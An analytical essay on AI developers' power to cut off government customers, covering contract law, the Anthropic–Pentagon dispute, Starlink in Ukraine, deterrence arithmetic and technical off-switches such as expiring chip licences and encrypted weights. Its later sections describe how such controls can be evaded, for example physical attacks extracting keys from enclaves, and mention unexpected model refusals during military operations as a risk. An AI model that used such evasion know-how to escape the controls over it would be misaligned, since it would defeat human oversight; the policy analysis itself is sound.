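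Whether a developer may cut off access can depend on which law governs the contract. California's Civil Code excuses a party that the law prevents from performing, even if the contract says otherwise, so a Californian company could obey a binding US order to cut off access despite having promised not to. English law generally lets companies give up termination rights if the wording is clear. When a contract involves illegality, English judges weigh the purpose of the law in question, other public policies and whether refusing to enforce the contract would be proportionate.

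German law is less favourable to non-termination clauses. Either side can end a long-term contract for a compelling reason, such as serious misconduct by the other, and the parties can't fully exclude this right in advance. A developer whose contract was under German law might therefore be able to end it over grave misuse despite such a clause, even if continuing the service would not be a crime.

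Some contracts make their promises subject to mandatory law, meaning law that the parties can't avoid by agreement. This wording helps only if it is clear whose law counts. An American export order is mandatory for an American developer, but a European customer could argue that the contract meant only European law. In the Tsargrad case, the High Court considered a "mandatory law proviso" in YouTube's clause on which courts should hear disputes.

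English courts normally excuse a party from doing something that is illegal in the place where it must be done, but they are less willing to excuse it because another country forbids it. If an American company serves a customer from a data centre in London, a US government order to cut off the customer may not be a complete defence in an English court.

The Nimbus contract would be hard to escape. Israeli law probably governs it, since it was a government tender. Under that law, a contract is void if its content or purpose is illegal, immoral or contrary to public policy. Israeli judges would presumably interpret those terms, and they may view a foreign court's order or a military operation very differently from judges in Paris. A Google spokesperson called the idea that the company would evade its legal obligations "categorically wrong", according to Engadget's *Google and Amazon's Israeli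 cloud contracts*. Google therefore seems to believe it could obey a binding order to stop service, but its statement does not show that it could cut off service for misuse without one.

A customer and a provider may also choose arbitration instead of a court. Google Cloud's *Regional Modifications* combine Californian law with the rules of the London Court of International Arbitration for customers in some regions. The winning party can enforce the arbitrators' decision in most countries, but a national court can reject it if it violates that country's public policy. A provider that loses the arbitration might therefore still resist paying in a country whose judges find the promise contrary to public policy.

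### Example: a provider that is aiding torture

Tarn, an imaginary Californian cloud company, hosts a language model for a foreign interior ministry. Their contract is governed by Californian law, sends disputes to arbitration in London, and forbids Tarn from suspending service for any reason. A Tarn engineer in Paris discovers that the ministry uses the model to identify members of a religious minority from their messages. Police then imprison and torture the people identified as part of a systematic campaign, which would probably be a crime against humanity.

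Nobody can validly promise to help with such a crime, and the non-termination clause would not protect Tarn's managers from prosecution. An arbitrator would almost certainly refuse to order Tarn to keep picking out victims. Lawyers would still argue about whether what Tarn was doing when it stopped counted as helping under the law.

The International Criminal Court can't try companies, but it can try staff who are nationals of a member state, according to SOMO's *Obligations of Third States and Corporations to Prevent and Punish Genocide* (2024). It can also try them if the crime takes place in a member state. Article 25(3)(c) of its founding treaty covers people who provide the means for a crime, but only if they act "for the purpose of facilitating" it. Tarn's managers would reply that their purpose was to earn hosting fees. Some lawyers think a supplier who carries on knowing the consequences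 can still meet this test, while others think the supplier must want the crime to succeed.

Other courts have applied a less demanding test for complicity. The UN tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda convicted people who knowingly gave substantial help to a crime, even if they didn't share the perpetrators' aims. In 2021, France's highest court similarly held that a company could be complicit in crimes against humanity without wanting them to happen. That case involved Lafarge, a cement company accused of paying the Islamic State group to keep a Syrian factory open. Tarn's greatest legal risk might therefore come from its Paris office.

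Victims would have less chance in an American civil court. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026), members of the Falun Gong religious movement alleged that Cisco had built surveillance technology that helped China find and persecute them. On 23 June 2026 the court ruled that judges may not create new rights to sue under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that victims of abuses abroad had long relied on. It also held that the Torture Victim Protection Act does not cover people who merely aid a torturer. The Alien Tort Statute now offers little beyond three historically recognised claims, according to Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Further Limits Liability Under the ATS and TVPA*.

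After the ruling, Tarn can no longer plausibly argue in the arbitration that it had to stop to avoid being sued under those two laws. It would have to rely on criminal law or public policy instead. Aiding torture is still illegal, because federal criminal laws against torture, war crimes and genocide remain in force.

The parties would also dispute what Tarn knew. According to The Intercept (2025), Google acknowledged in an internal document that it would be unable to oversee Israel's use of its tools. But knowing that a customer might commit abuses unseen is very different from knowing about a particular crime. The engineer's evidence would bring Tarn much closer to knowing about one, and managers who deliberately avoided looking at it could not safely rely on their ignorance. Their position would get worse with each day that Tarn continued the service.

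Standard cloud terms would let Tarn suspend the ministry if it reasonably believed the ministry had broken the rules. The non-termination clause would probably require Tarn to prove that continuing the service was illegal or contrary to public policy. If the engineer had misread the files, Tarn could owe damages even though it acted in good faith. Blocking only the searches for members of the minority would be safer than closing the ministry's whole account, particularly if the ministry also used the model to dispatch ambulances.

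The company would have to pay for a mistaken suspension, but individual managers could go to prison for knowingly continuing to provide access. This would give a manager who believed the engineer a strong personal reason to block the searches that night and leave the contract dispute for later.

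## Should a company be able to cut off a government?

A company should be free to turn down a government's business and to set limits before it signs a contract. It also has a good case for stopping service after a serious breach, if the cutoff is narrow and nobody's life depends on the service at that moment. The case for letting it approve or reject individual military operations is weak. People on both sides often treat these four powers as one, which makes their disagreement seem larger than it is.

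### Four powers

Suppose a benefits agency buys a model to answer letters and then uses it to rank claimants by their politics. The developer could have refused to sell to the agency. It could have sold the model on condition that nobody use it for political profiling, and stopped the service if the agency broke that condition. Or it could have made the agency ask permission each time it wanted to analyse somebody's posts.

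Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting something like the last of these, "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military, according to the order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's chief executive replied that such decisions belong to the military and that the company's limits concerned only "high-level usage areas" (Amodei, 2026, *Where things stand with the Department of War*). Anthropic was defending limits set in advance. But if the Pentagon's Emil Michael is right that Anthropic's leaders expected a phone call before any exception, they had made the distinction between such limits and a veto less clear, because a limit with exceptions on request can become a power to approve operations.

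The main objections to a supplier's control apply very unequally to the four powers.

| Objection | Refusing a contract | Setting limits in advance | Stopping after a breach | Approving operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elected governments should decide | Weak if rivals exist | Moderate | Weak if the government agreed to the limit | Strong |
| A cutoff can kill people | Weak | Weak, unless the model itself refuses | Strong during an operation | Strong |
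| Companies err or act politically | Weak | Weak, since the buyer sees the terms | Strong | Strong |
| Bystanders suffer | Weak | Weak | Strong if the cutoff is broad | Moderate |
| The supplier's home government may take over the power | Moderate, through export bans | Weak | Strong | Strong |

### Elected officials and private limits

Voters can remove a president and Congress can outlaw a use of AI, but the public can't vote out a supplier's chief executive. O’Neill, the chief legal affairs officer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank close to President Trump, raised a related objection in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*. O’Neill (2026) argued that a company that sells to the military and markets itself as indispensable can't decide when the country may use its technology to defend itself. O'Neill's colleague Thayer accepts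 that a company may refuse to sell to the government, but objects to "a private veto over lawful operations" once its product is embedded in military systems.

The usual reply is that the government can buy from another company. A group of former judges who supported Anthropic wrote that "no one is trying to force the Department to contract with Anthropic", according to KVIA, a Texas television station. Hegseth told the company in February that he had many other vendors, but that was an exaggeration at the time, at least for classified work. Until shortly before the dispute, Anthropic had been the only leading developer approved for classified military networks, according to the Associated Press report in Newsday. By May the Pentagon had agreements with several rivals, which made one supplier's limits much easier to avoid. But if every leading developer insisted on the same limits, those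 limits would in effect become national policy without a vote.

AFPI's point about embedded suppliers is strongest against a company that adds conditions once the customer depends on it. Anthropic's Pentagon contracts, however, had never covered mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), and the company gave up most of its other restrictions during the talks. The Pentagon therefore knew about both limits before it began to depend on Claude. But it couldn't know that Anthropic wouldn't add more, and its lawyer warned the appeals court of a "very real prospect of new red lines", Axios reported.

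Four technology trade associations defended suppliers' conditions in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). They noted that Congress has told agencies for more than thirty years to buy commercial products where practicable, and that such products normally come with commercial terms. By this argument, elected legislators have already accepted that suppliers will set some conditions. The associations had an interest in making this argument, and federal contracts often override suppliers' terms, as GSA's ban on suspension does. But the argument makes it harder to call a supplier's limits undemocratic just because a company wrote them.

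### Gaps in the law and in the models

The Pentagon sought Anthropic's permission only for lawful uses, but Amodei answered that the law has not caught up with what AI makes possible. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Most of these records reveal little on their own, but a powerful model could automatically assemble them into a picture of each person's life, for the whole population. ACLU and CDT (2026), two American civil-liberties groups, also warned the appeals court about applying AI to the data that the Pentagon and other agencies collect.

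One objection to Anthropic's refusal is that Congress should close the gap. Legislators may have left some surveillance legal on purpose, and a company that forbids it is weighing privacy against security on their behalf. But Anthropic can only decline to help with surveillance, and the government may use other tools. A refusal also gives Congress time to decide before officials build a system covering the whole country, which they would probably be reluctant to dismantle.

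Amodei's case on autonomous weapons depends more on engineering. He wrote that today's models are not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a human, although he accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but he said the Pentagon had not accepted. According to *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic’s Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026), nearly 50 employees of Google and OpenAI, whose companies stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion, told the court that no current system could safely choose and attack targets without a human.

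A developer knows how its model fails in tests but much less about the battlefield. The Pentagon can run its own tests, and a commander may reasonably prefer an unreliable weapon to none. These are good reasons not to let a developer judge individual operations, but weaker reasons to reject a limit set in advance, which the developer can base on its test results and relax as its models improve.

Some critics think Anthropic's limits allow too much. Access Now, the Center for Constitutional Rights and two other groups filed a brief supporting neither side. As Lima-Strong and Hendrix summarise it, the groups argued that the military's use of Claude was already illegal because people had too little time to check whether the targets it selected were lawful. They accused the Pentagon and Anthropic of jointly committing war crimes. If they are right about the targeting, a ban on fully autonomous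 weapons does not address much of the problem, and the company's published limits may reassure the public more than they should.

### Cutoffs during an operation

Michael traced his alarm to the January 2026 raid in which US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Afterwards Anthropic asked Palantir, a military software company, whether the operation had used Claude, a question Anthropic called routine. Michael wondered what would happen in the next such raid if "this software went down, some guardrail picked up, some refusal happened" (Fortune, 2026).

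Outages and model refusals are separate risks, and both can occur without anyone at the company cutting off the military. Any supplier's software can crash. The Pentagon can test a model for refusals, though testing may miss rare ones.

A developer that hosts its own model could shut it off in the middle of a raid and leave soldiers without information they were relying on. Anthropic did not ask for this power, and Amodei promised to keep supplying the Pentagon, at nominal cost and with help from Anthropic's engineers, for as long as the Pentagon needed to change suppliers and the government allowed Anthropic to continue.

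Some of Anthropic's supporters also strengthened the case against sudden cutoffs. Newsday reported that 22 former military leaders, including past secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force, had warned the court that "sudden uncertainty" over a technology embedded in military platforms could disrupt planning and put soldiers at risk. They were criticising Hegseth, but soldiers would face the same danger if the supplier caused the uncertainty.

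The trade associations likewise argued that a company can't easily uninstall Claude, partly because nobody can cleanly remove the code it has written for other products. But that code would keep working after a supplier withdrew the model, so in this respect a supplier's cutoff would do less damage than a government order to remove everything Claude had worked on.

Continuing a service can also kill people. Tarn, the imaginary cloud company whose customer uses a model to find people to torture, would endanger more people by waiting than by blocking the searches. A developer that learns of misuse has to consider who would be hurt if it cut off the service immediately, and who would be hurt if it didn't. If either choice would put people at risk, it should block only the abuse.

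### Mistakes, politics and bystanders

A supplier usually has to judge a government on incomplete evidence. Microsoft acted against Unit 8200 without opening the unit's files. EFF, the digital-rights group, thinks Google and Amazon should be ready to act on less evidence than Microsoft had. It has asked them to commit to suspending or restricting services wherever there is a credible risk of serious human-rights harm, even without definitive proof of misuse. EFF concedes that conclusive public evidence has not emerged against every company, but it calls waiting for such proof in these circumstances "willful blindness". Its best example is Microsoft, which found the misuse only after a leak.

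EFF's standard would stop more abuse but also cause more mistaken cutoffs. Wrongly blocking one kind of search might set an agency's work back a few days, while wrongly suspending a whole Nimbus account could disrupt an airport. A credible risk may be enough to justify blocking a kind of search, but suspending an account needs much stronger evidence.

A company might also cut off a government for the wrong reasons. Israeli officials feared that employees or shareholders would push Google and Amazon into a boycott, and a supplier's staff may be partisan or badly informed about a war. But staff can also be right when managers are wrong, as were the insiders who helped expose Unit 8200's archive. Staff pressure is therefore a good reason to investigate a customer, but it isn't enough by itself to justify cutting one off.

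Companies can't avoid making political judgments about governments. Amodei wrote that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, some of which the Pentagon had designated as Chinese military companies. The argument from elected officials concerns a democracy's control of its own armed forces, so a developer that accepted it completely would still have to decide what to do about a foreign police force that used its model to hunt dissidents.

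The company's own responsibility is hardest to deny in that case. Its managers can't excuse helping with torture by saying that the customer was a government. The same reasoning supports the freedom not to sell, which is the least controversial of the four powers. Even AFPI accepts it, though the Defense Production Act may let a US president override it.

The strongest reason to keep a cutoff narrow is that a broad one harms bystanders. If a state's hospitals and police share one account and the provider closes it over the police's conduct, patients suffer for something they had no part in. A government can also exploit this by putting its hospitals, airports and intelligence services under one contract. A full cutoff would then do so much harm that a decent supplier would hesitate to impose one, even if the intelligence services had misused the product.

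### European fears of an American switch

European advocates of digital sovereignty worry less that a supplier will wrongly cut off a ministry than that the US government will make the decision. Bert Hubert, a Dutch technologist, argued in February 2025 that European governments could no longer safely move to American cloud services. The next month, dozens of companies and trade groups, including Airbus, signed an open letter from the EuroStack campaign asking the European Commission to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology.

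The Fable 5 shutdown supports their fear, because a US directive cut off every customer in the world within hours. A developer can sincerely promise a European ministry that it will suspend service only for misuse, but the same controls let it carry out an order from its own government to cut the ministry off. Isolated hosting would protect the ministry from such an order, but it would also prevent the developer from cutting off service when that is justified.

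Switching to a European supplier would change which government has influence over a cutoff. Nayara, an Indian refiner, lost its Microsoft services after the EU imposed sanctions. European voters may still prefer a European supplier because they have far more influence over Brussels than over Washington, but an Indian customer would gain nothing from the switch.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Governments had argued about suppliers' power in war before the dispute over Claude. Two days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine asked Elon Musk for Starlink, the satellite internet service of his rocket company, SpaceX. Ukraine's army came to rely on it for communications and steering drones.

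The best-known incident involved a Ukrainian attack that year on the Russian fleet near Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. In a biography of Musk published in September 2023, Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had told engineers to turn off coverage near the Crimean coast, and that Ukraine's explosive sea drones lost their connection and washed ashore. Musk replied that SpaceX had never activated coverage there, and that he had refused an emergency request to extend it because SpaceX would have been complicit in a major act of war. He later added that US sanctions barred service in Crimea without government approval, and that he would have obeyed an order from President Biden. Isaacson corrected his account, saying the Ukrainians had wrongly believed coverage reached Crimea.

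The second allegation is more serious. In July 2025 Reuters, citing three people familiar with the order, reported that Musk had shut off working coverage in late September 2022 as Ukrainian troops advanced in the Kherson region. Soldiers lost contact, and an attempt to encircle Russian forces in Beryslav stalled, although Ukraine later retook the town. According to the sources, Musk feared that Russia would respond with nuclear weapons. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

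Critics see these events as proof that one businessman had too much power over a war. Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said Musk's decision on Crimea had left the Russian fleet free to fire missiles at Ukrainian cities. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for an investigation into whether a billionaire was conducting US foreign policy. SpaceX's defenders answer that no company should have to join an attack it thinks could start a wider war. SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said in February 2023 that the company had never intended Starlink to be used as a weapon and had taken steps to stop Ukraine from controlling drones with it.

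Which lesson is right depends partly on the facts. If coverage had always stopped short of Crimea, Musk was keeping to an existing limit, but he also refused a request for an exception and so helped decide the outcome of a single operation. Ukraine would still have sent out its drones without knowing where the service ended, which suggests that a limit set in advance is fair only if the customer knows about it. If Musk did cut coverage around Kherson, the arguments for withdrawing access after misuse do not support his decision, because he stopped a service in the middle of a battle for his own reasons and did not accuse Ukraine of breaking a rule.

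Governments have since tried to depend less on Musk's judgment. The Pentagon confirmed in June 2023 that it was buying Starlink service for Ukraine, which gave it a contract to enforce. In early 2025 Reuters reported that US negotiators, in talks over Ukraine's minerals, had raised the possibility of cutting off the country's Starlink access. Musk denied the report. A few weeks later, in March, Poland, which pays for many of Ukraine's terminals, said it would look for other suppliers if SpaceX proved unreliable.

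SpaceX's control has also helped Ukraine. Russian troops had been using Starlink terminals obtained through intermediaries. In February 2026 SpaceX began disconnecting terminals in Ukraine that the Ukrainian authorities had not registered, and many Russian units lost their connection. SpaceX could do this without cutting off the Ukrainian army because Ukraine had given it a list of the terminals to keep connected.

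## How could a right to withdraw access be made credible?

A right to withdraw access deters misuse only if the customer expects the developer to use it and expects to be worse off without access. Contract terms and technical controls can strengthen both expectations. Few of them work well on an isolated network, and most are much less effective if the customer can switch to a rival.

### Commitment and a simple test

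In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained that people often disbelieve threats because carrying one out usually hurts the person who made it, so they expect that person to back down. His remedy was commitment, which means arranging in advance for backing down to hurt more. In one of his examples, a house buyer makes a binding bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. The seller then has good reason to believe that the buyer won't raise his offer.

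In later work, Schelling added that a threat needs a matching assurance. A warning to stop or be shot works only on someone who expects to be safe after stopping. Similarly, a customer that thinks it may lose access even if it obeys the usage policy, through a false alarm or a foreign sanctions order, has less reason to obey it.

As a rough test, the right to withdraw access deters misuse when:

chance of detection × chance that the developer acts × customer's loss from a cutoff > customer's gain from misuse

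Suppose a customer would gain $10 million from a forbidden use and lose $40 million from a cutoff. These figures, like the others in the table, are invented. If the developer has a 0.5 chance of detecting the misuse and a 0.4 chance of acting on it once detected, the customer's expected loss is 0.5 × 0.4 × $40 million, or $8 million. A customer that cares only about money would go ahead. If a ready substitute halved the loss from a cutoff, the misuse would be even more attractive.

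| Case | Detection | Action | Expected loss | Expected loss with a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.4 | $8 million | $4 million |
| Better detection only | 0.9 | 0.4 | $14.4 million | $7.2 million |
| Firmer action only | 0.5 | 0.8 | $16 million | $8 million |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.8 | $28.8 million | $14.4 million |

The developer can push the expected loss above $10 million by improving either detection or action if there is no substitute, but has to improve both if there is one.

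False alarms also weaken deterrence. If an honest customer has a 5% chance of losing access by mistake, its expected loss is already $2 million, so under the starting assumptions misuse would add only $6 million.

Real customers don't know these probabilities and have to guess them from how the developer has treated others. The people who order the misuse may not be the ones who suffer from the cutoff. For example, an intelligence chief might get the intercepted calls while the tax office loses its software. The test is therefore more useful for comparing designs than for predicting what a particular customer will do.

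### What the developer weighs

How likely the developer is to act depends on what a cutoff would cost it in lost revenue, damages and retaliation. Suppose a contract has $30 million of profit left to earn, and the developer sees a 10% chance of paying $50 million in damages and a 5% chance of government retaliation costing $2 billion. The expected costs are $30 million, $5 million and $100 million. These numbers are also invented, but a developer that has watched Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon could reasonably treat retaliation as the largest expected cost.

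Contract terms can reduce the first two costs. Payment in advance protects revenue, and a cap limits damages. Contract terms offer less protection against retaliation, particularly because the D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon treat a contractual limit as a supply chain risk. An agreed procedure might still help a little, because a government would look worse if it punished a company for following steps the government had agreed to.

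A developer can also give itself stronger reasons to act on misuse. It could publish how many large customers it suspends each year, or give the decision to an officer whose pay doesn't depend on sales. It could also promise to pay $5 million to charity if an auditor finds that it knew about serious misuse for 30 days and did nothing, which would be closer to the house buyer's bet. But this promise could give staff a reason not to look for misuse, so the company would also have to promise a minimum amount of monitoring.

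### Contract designs

| Design | Effect on the test | Main cost to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow written triggers | Firmer action, fewer mistaken cutoffs | Gives up the listed uses for the whole contract |
| Audit rights | Better detection | Outsiders see confidential work |
| Staged suspension | Firmer action, but a smaller loss at first | Must plan for partial outages |
| Outside arbiter | Firmer action in clear cases, less in doubtful ones | Fees, and no final say |
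| Wind-down period | Smaller loss, but firmer action because damages fall | May pay two suppliers for a time |
| Exceptions for life-critical services | Firmer action, slightly smaller loss | Must keep those services in separate accounts |
| Capped damages | Firmer action | Bears most of the cost of a mistaken cutoff |
| Matching terms for hosts and integrators | Better detection, firmer action | Fewer willing integrators, higher prices |

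A developer's lawyers can't predict how a court would read a ban on "harmful use", so they may advise against relying on it, even though it appears to give the developer wide power. It is much easier to prove that a customer broke a ban on identifying people's religion from their messages, and the customer can train its staff to obey it. Narrow bans miss misuse that nobody foresaw, but a contract can partly cover this by giving the developer a reserve power to block a use that puts lives in immediate danger.

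Audits work best against frequent misuse. If 1% of the requests from Harrow, the imaginary debt collector, produce forged letters, an auditor who reads 300 requests at random has a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If only 1 in 10,000 do, the chance falls to 3%. The audit also fails if the auditor doesn't recognise a forged letter or if Harrow has moved the forgeries to another account.

Staged suspension follows Schelling's suggestion to break one large threat into a series of smaller ones. By carrying out the first, a developer shows that it will probably carry out the next. But smaller steps also hurt the customer less. Suppose the chance of action rises from 0.4 to 0.9 because the first step costs the customer only $10 million. With detection at 0.5, the expected loss falls from $8 million to $4.5 million. The first step should therefore remove the gain from the misuse, if possible.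 Blocking the forged letters does this, because Harrow can't profit from them without producing them.

An outside arbiter protects the developer from the charge that it acted for political reasons. Under British construction law, either side of a building contract can take a dispute to an adjudicator, who normally decides within 28 days. Both sides must comply immediately, though either can take the matter to court later. A similar procedure for AI contracts would be far quicker than a federal contract claim, but 28 days is a long time for a serious abuse to continue, so the developer would need the right to block the disputed use in the meantime. The two sides should name the arbiter when they sign the contract, since they are unlikely to agree on one during a dispute.

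An exception for life-critical services should cover only permitted uses, just as a wind-down period should. The contract should also name the excepted services, so that a ministry can't run its surveillance through the ambulance service's account.

As *AB v CD* showed, a cap on damages can make a court more willing to order a supplier to restore service. A fixed payment for mistaken suspensions might reassure honest customers more. If the developer had to pay three times the daily fee for each day, Harrow would get $40,000 for a ten-day suspension. That is far less than the $1.5 million a week it might lose, but Harrow would not have to sue to get the payment.

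None of these terms helps much if the developer's contract is only with an integrator. The integrator has to put the same terms in its contract with the final customer, and the host has to promise to carry out a valid request quickly. The integrator and the host will both want protection in return, such as the final customer's promise not to sue them for complying.

### A sample clause and a military customer

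A clause combining most of these designs might read:

1. The customer will not use the model for the purposes listed in Annex A. The developer may not add to Annex A during the contract.
2. If the developer has reasonable grounds, set out in writing, to believe that the customer is using the model for a listed purpose, it may block that use on 24 hours' notice, or immediately if waiting would endanger life.
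3. If the use continues, the developer may ask the arbiter named in Annex B to authorise suspension of the accounts involved. The arbiter will decide within 14 days, and both sides will comply unless a court rules otherwise.
4. No suspension may affect the life-critical services listed in Annex C. The customer may not use those services for a purpose listed in Annex A.
5. If the arbiter finds that the developer lacked reasonable grounds, the developer will restore service immediately and pay three times the fees for the period lost. It will owe nothing further.
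6. Every host and integrator will carry out a block or suspension within four hours of the developer's notice. The customer will not hold them liable for doing so.

Suppose a defence ministry receives this draft, in which Annex A lists mass surveillance of the country's own citizens and fully autonomous weapons. The ministry would first object that the developer could interfere with an operation. This objection is weak for surveillance, because blocking searches of citizens' records would rarely endanger a soldier, but strong for autonomous weapons, because a block could disable a drone during a battle. The developer could agree to block weapons use only in missions that begin after the notice. A commander might then stretch one mission over several months, so the exception for missions already under way would need a time limit of perhaps 72 hours.

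The ministry would also object that the evidence is secret. A retired judge with a security clearance could serve as arbiter, but the ministry might still refuse to show the judge its files. The developer could ask for a rule that lets the arbiter treat such a refusal as evidence of misuse. The ministry would probably resist that rule more than any other part of the clause.

The ministry's lawyers might add that an elected government should decide which lawful uses are acceptable. The clause partly meets this objection because the ministry would agree to the list of prohibited uses, and the developer could not add to it later. If the ministry refused any list, the developer would have to sell without limits or not sell at all. With several rivals willing to sell, the ministry would probably accept the arbiter but remove the developer's right to block.

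In a US federal contract, the parties would also have to write the right to withdraw access into the schedule, because the standard terms require a supplier to keep performing during a dispute. If the model ran on an isolated network, the developer could not block access itself and could only ask the government customer to do so.

### Monitoring terms

The 30-day retention rule that Anthropic introduced with Fable 5 has become the default for its most capable models. By November 2026, the rule applied under Anthropic's *Covered Models* to the Fable and Mythos models up to version 5.2, on every platform. Anthropic said in June that the rule helped it research and stop attempts to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but that it "carries real costs for us with customers" (Anthropic).

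OpenAI saw an opportunity to compete. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that in August the company previewed a system that would let businesses use its most advanced models without OpenAI retaining their data. Automated software looks for patterns across many requests, either in the customer's own storage or in storage that only the customer can unlock. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company receives only the category and severity of suspected misuse. It can use this information to decide on enforcement, and the customer can appeal by sharing the content.

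Anthropic has since relaxed its rule. Eligible businesses can use the Fable models without retention for their internal work until it introduces Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the system that keeps logs in the customer's own cloud. Anthropic says it designed that system with more than 100 customers, so OpenAI's offer may not have caused the change. Still, a developer that insists on intrusive monitoring risks losing business to one that doesn't.

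Anthropic's new system sends warnings only to the customer, while OpenAI's also sends a signal to OpenAI, so OpenAI's should better deter a dishonest management. But that signal contains only a category and a severity score, which is weak evidence for cutting off a client worth $50 million a year. A contract could help by giving the customer ten days to explain a serious warning and letting the developer suspend access if the customer doesn't respond.

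Anthropic can also withdraw the temporary exemption from retention as a first sanction for misuse. This costs it almost no revenue and makes further misuse easier to detect.

None of this helps on an isolated network, where the logs stay with the customer and no signal reaches the developer. A customer could let security-cleared inspectors read the logs on site, but the customer would control what they saw.

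### Licences that expire

A developer that can't reach a copy of its model might still be able to stop it if the copy needs regular renewal to run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a version of this for AI chips, in which a cryptographic key lets a chip do a fixed amount of computing. When that allowance runs out, the chip shuts down or slows down until its operator gets another key.

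A licence that expires unless renewed works better than an off signal because the machine's owner controls what reaches the machine. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that the owner could block a message telling the machine to stop. The owner can't create a renewal, however. The paper also suggests softening a licence by always allowing a basic set of safe actions, which resembles a contract's exception for life-critical services.

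*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes such a design in detail. Each chip would contain thousands of small security circuits, each controlling an essential operation such as routing data. A circuit starts with an allowance of zero and generates a random number. The licensing authority signs that number with a secret key, and the circuit checks the signature before adding to its allowance. Every operation uses up some of the allowance. A licence can't be reused, because the circuit generates a new number for each request.

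To unlock a chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the parts those circuits control. Petrie estimated that 10,000 such circuits would take up about 0.5% of a chip like Nvidia's H100. The design is a proposal for future chips, meant mainly to stop a well-funded private group. A defence ministry would be a state actor with physical access to the chips, and Petrie treated stopping such an actor as a more ambitious goal.

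A quicker route may exist for chips already in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a firmware update might add expiring licences to them. In principle, these licences could work even on an isolated network, since someone could bring each renewal on a physical drive.

But all these designs lock a chip, whatever model it is running, and in most of them, regulators or treaty partners would issue the licences. An AI developer would need the chipmaker's cooperation or a licence tied to its own model. A licence checked only by ordinary software would be simpler to build, but a skilled customer could remove the check.

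How quickly a developer can withdraw access also depends on the length of the licence. With 30-day licences, a developer that discovers misuse at a random moment waits 15 days on average before the model stops. Harrow could produce another 3,000 forged letters in that time. Daily licences would cut the delay, but an honest customer's work would stop if a new licence failed to arrive. A submarine on a three-month patrol would need a licence for the whole patrol.

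The bigger weakness on isolated networks is detection. A developer that hears nothing about how a ministry uses its model has no grounds for refusing a renewal, so it would renew every time. It could require a usage report before each renewal, but a ministry hiding misuse would leave it out of the report. In the deterrence test, if the chance of detection is 0.05 and the chance of action is 0.8, the expected loss from a $40 million cutoff is only $1.6 million.

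Military customers would also dislike an expiring licence, because it would give the developer the off switch that the Pentagon feared Anthropic had.

### Encrypted weights and verified hardware

Another approach is to deliver the weights in encrypted form and release the key only to hardware that passes a check. This relies on a secure area of a processor, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, which keeps its contents hidden from the rest of the machine. In *Amulet* (2025), a research system for protecting models on users' own devices, the device sends a report proving that its enclave is genuine and has not been tampered with. The user then downloads the encrypted weights, and the key goes directly into the enclave, which decrypts them. The device's graphics chip is faster than the enclave but less trustworthy, so the enclave scrambles the weights before the chip does most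 of the calculation.

Some of this technology is already on the market. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, lists AMD and Intel processors and Nvidia's H100 among the chips with such enclaves. It recommends encryption in use mainly as a defence against attackers who break into a developer's servers. The loss of speed is small. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the slowdown from encrypting the link between processors at under 7% for a small Llama model and close to zero for a larger one.

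The survey also notes that users have to trust the cloud company to protect the machines from physical attack. That is reasonable when Amazon holds the machines, but much less so when they are held by the customer the developer wants to stop. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing under $1,000 to read the traffic between a processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves. A ministry that keeps the servers on its own premises could spend months on a similar attack.

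To be able to withdraw access, a developer needs to combine encryption with an expiring licence. Encryption alone is not enough because, once the enclave has the key, the model runs until somebody restarts the machine or the key expires. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes a related kind of licence, which ties a model's weights to one device so that nobody can move them to another. This would make it harder for a customer to pass the model on, but would not stop misuse on the original device.

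Encrypting a model's weights seems most useful when the model runs on a partner's cloud, such as a sovereign cloud in Germany. The developer could keep the partner's staff from copying the model and could refuse to renew the decryption key. If a hostile customer runs the model on its own servers, encryption only delays the customer from extracting the weights.

### Shared control of keys

A customer may fear that the developer will refuse a renewal for a bad reason or on its government's orders. Splitting control of the licence keys can reduce this risk. Petrie recommended that using the keys require several independent parties to cooperate, mainly so that a thief who stole one key could not issue licences. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* mentions the opposite arrangement, in which a licence from any one of a set of governments is enough. That protects customers well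 but makes a justified cutoff very difficult, because every government in the set would have to refuse.

A compromise would give one key each to the developer, the customer and an outside arbiter, and require two of the three for a renewal. The customer would always approve renewal, so the model would stop only if both the developer and the arbiter refused. If each refuses in 80% of misuse cases and 5% of honest cases, and they decide independently, the chance of stopping a misuser falls from 80% under the developer's sole control to 64%. The chance of wrongly stopping an honest customer falls twentyfold, from 5% to 0.25%.

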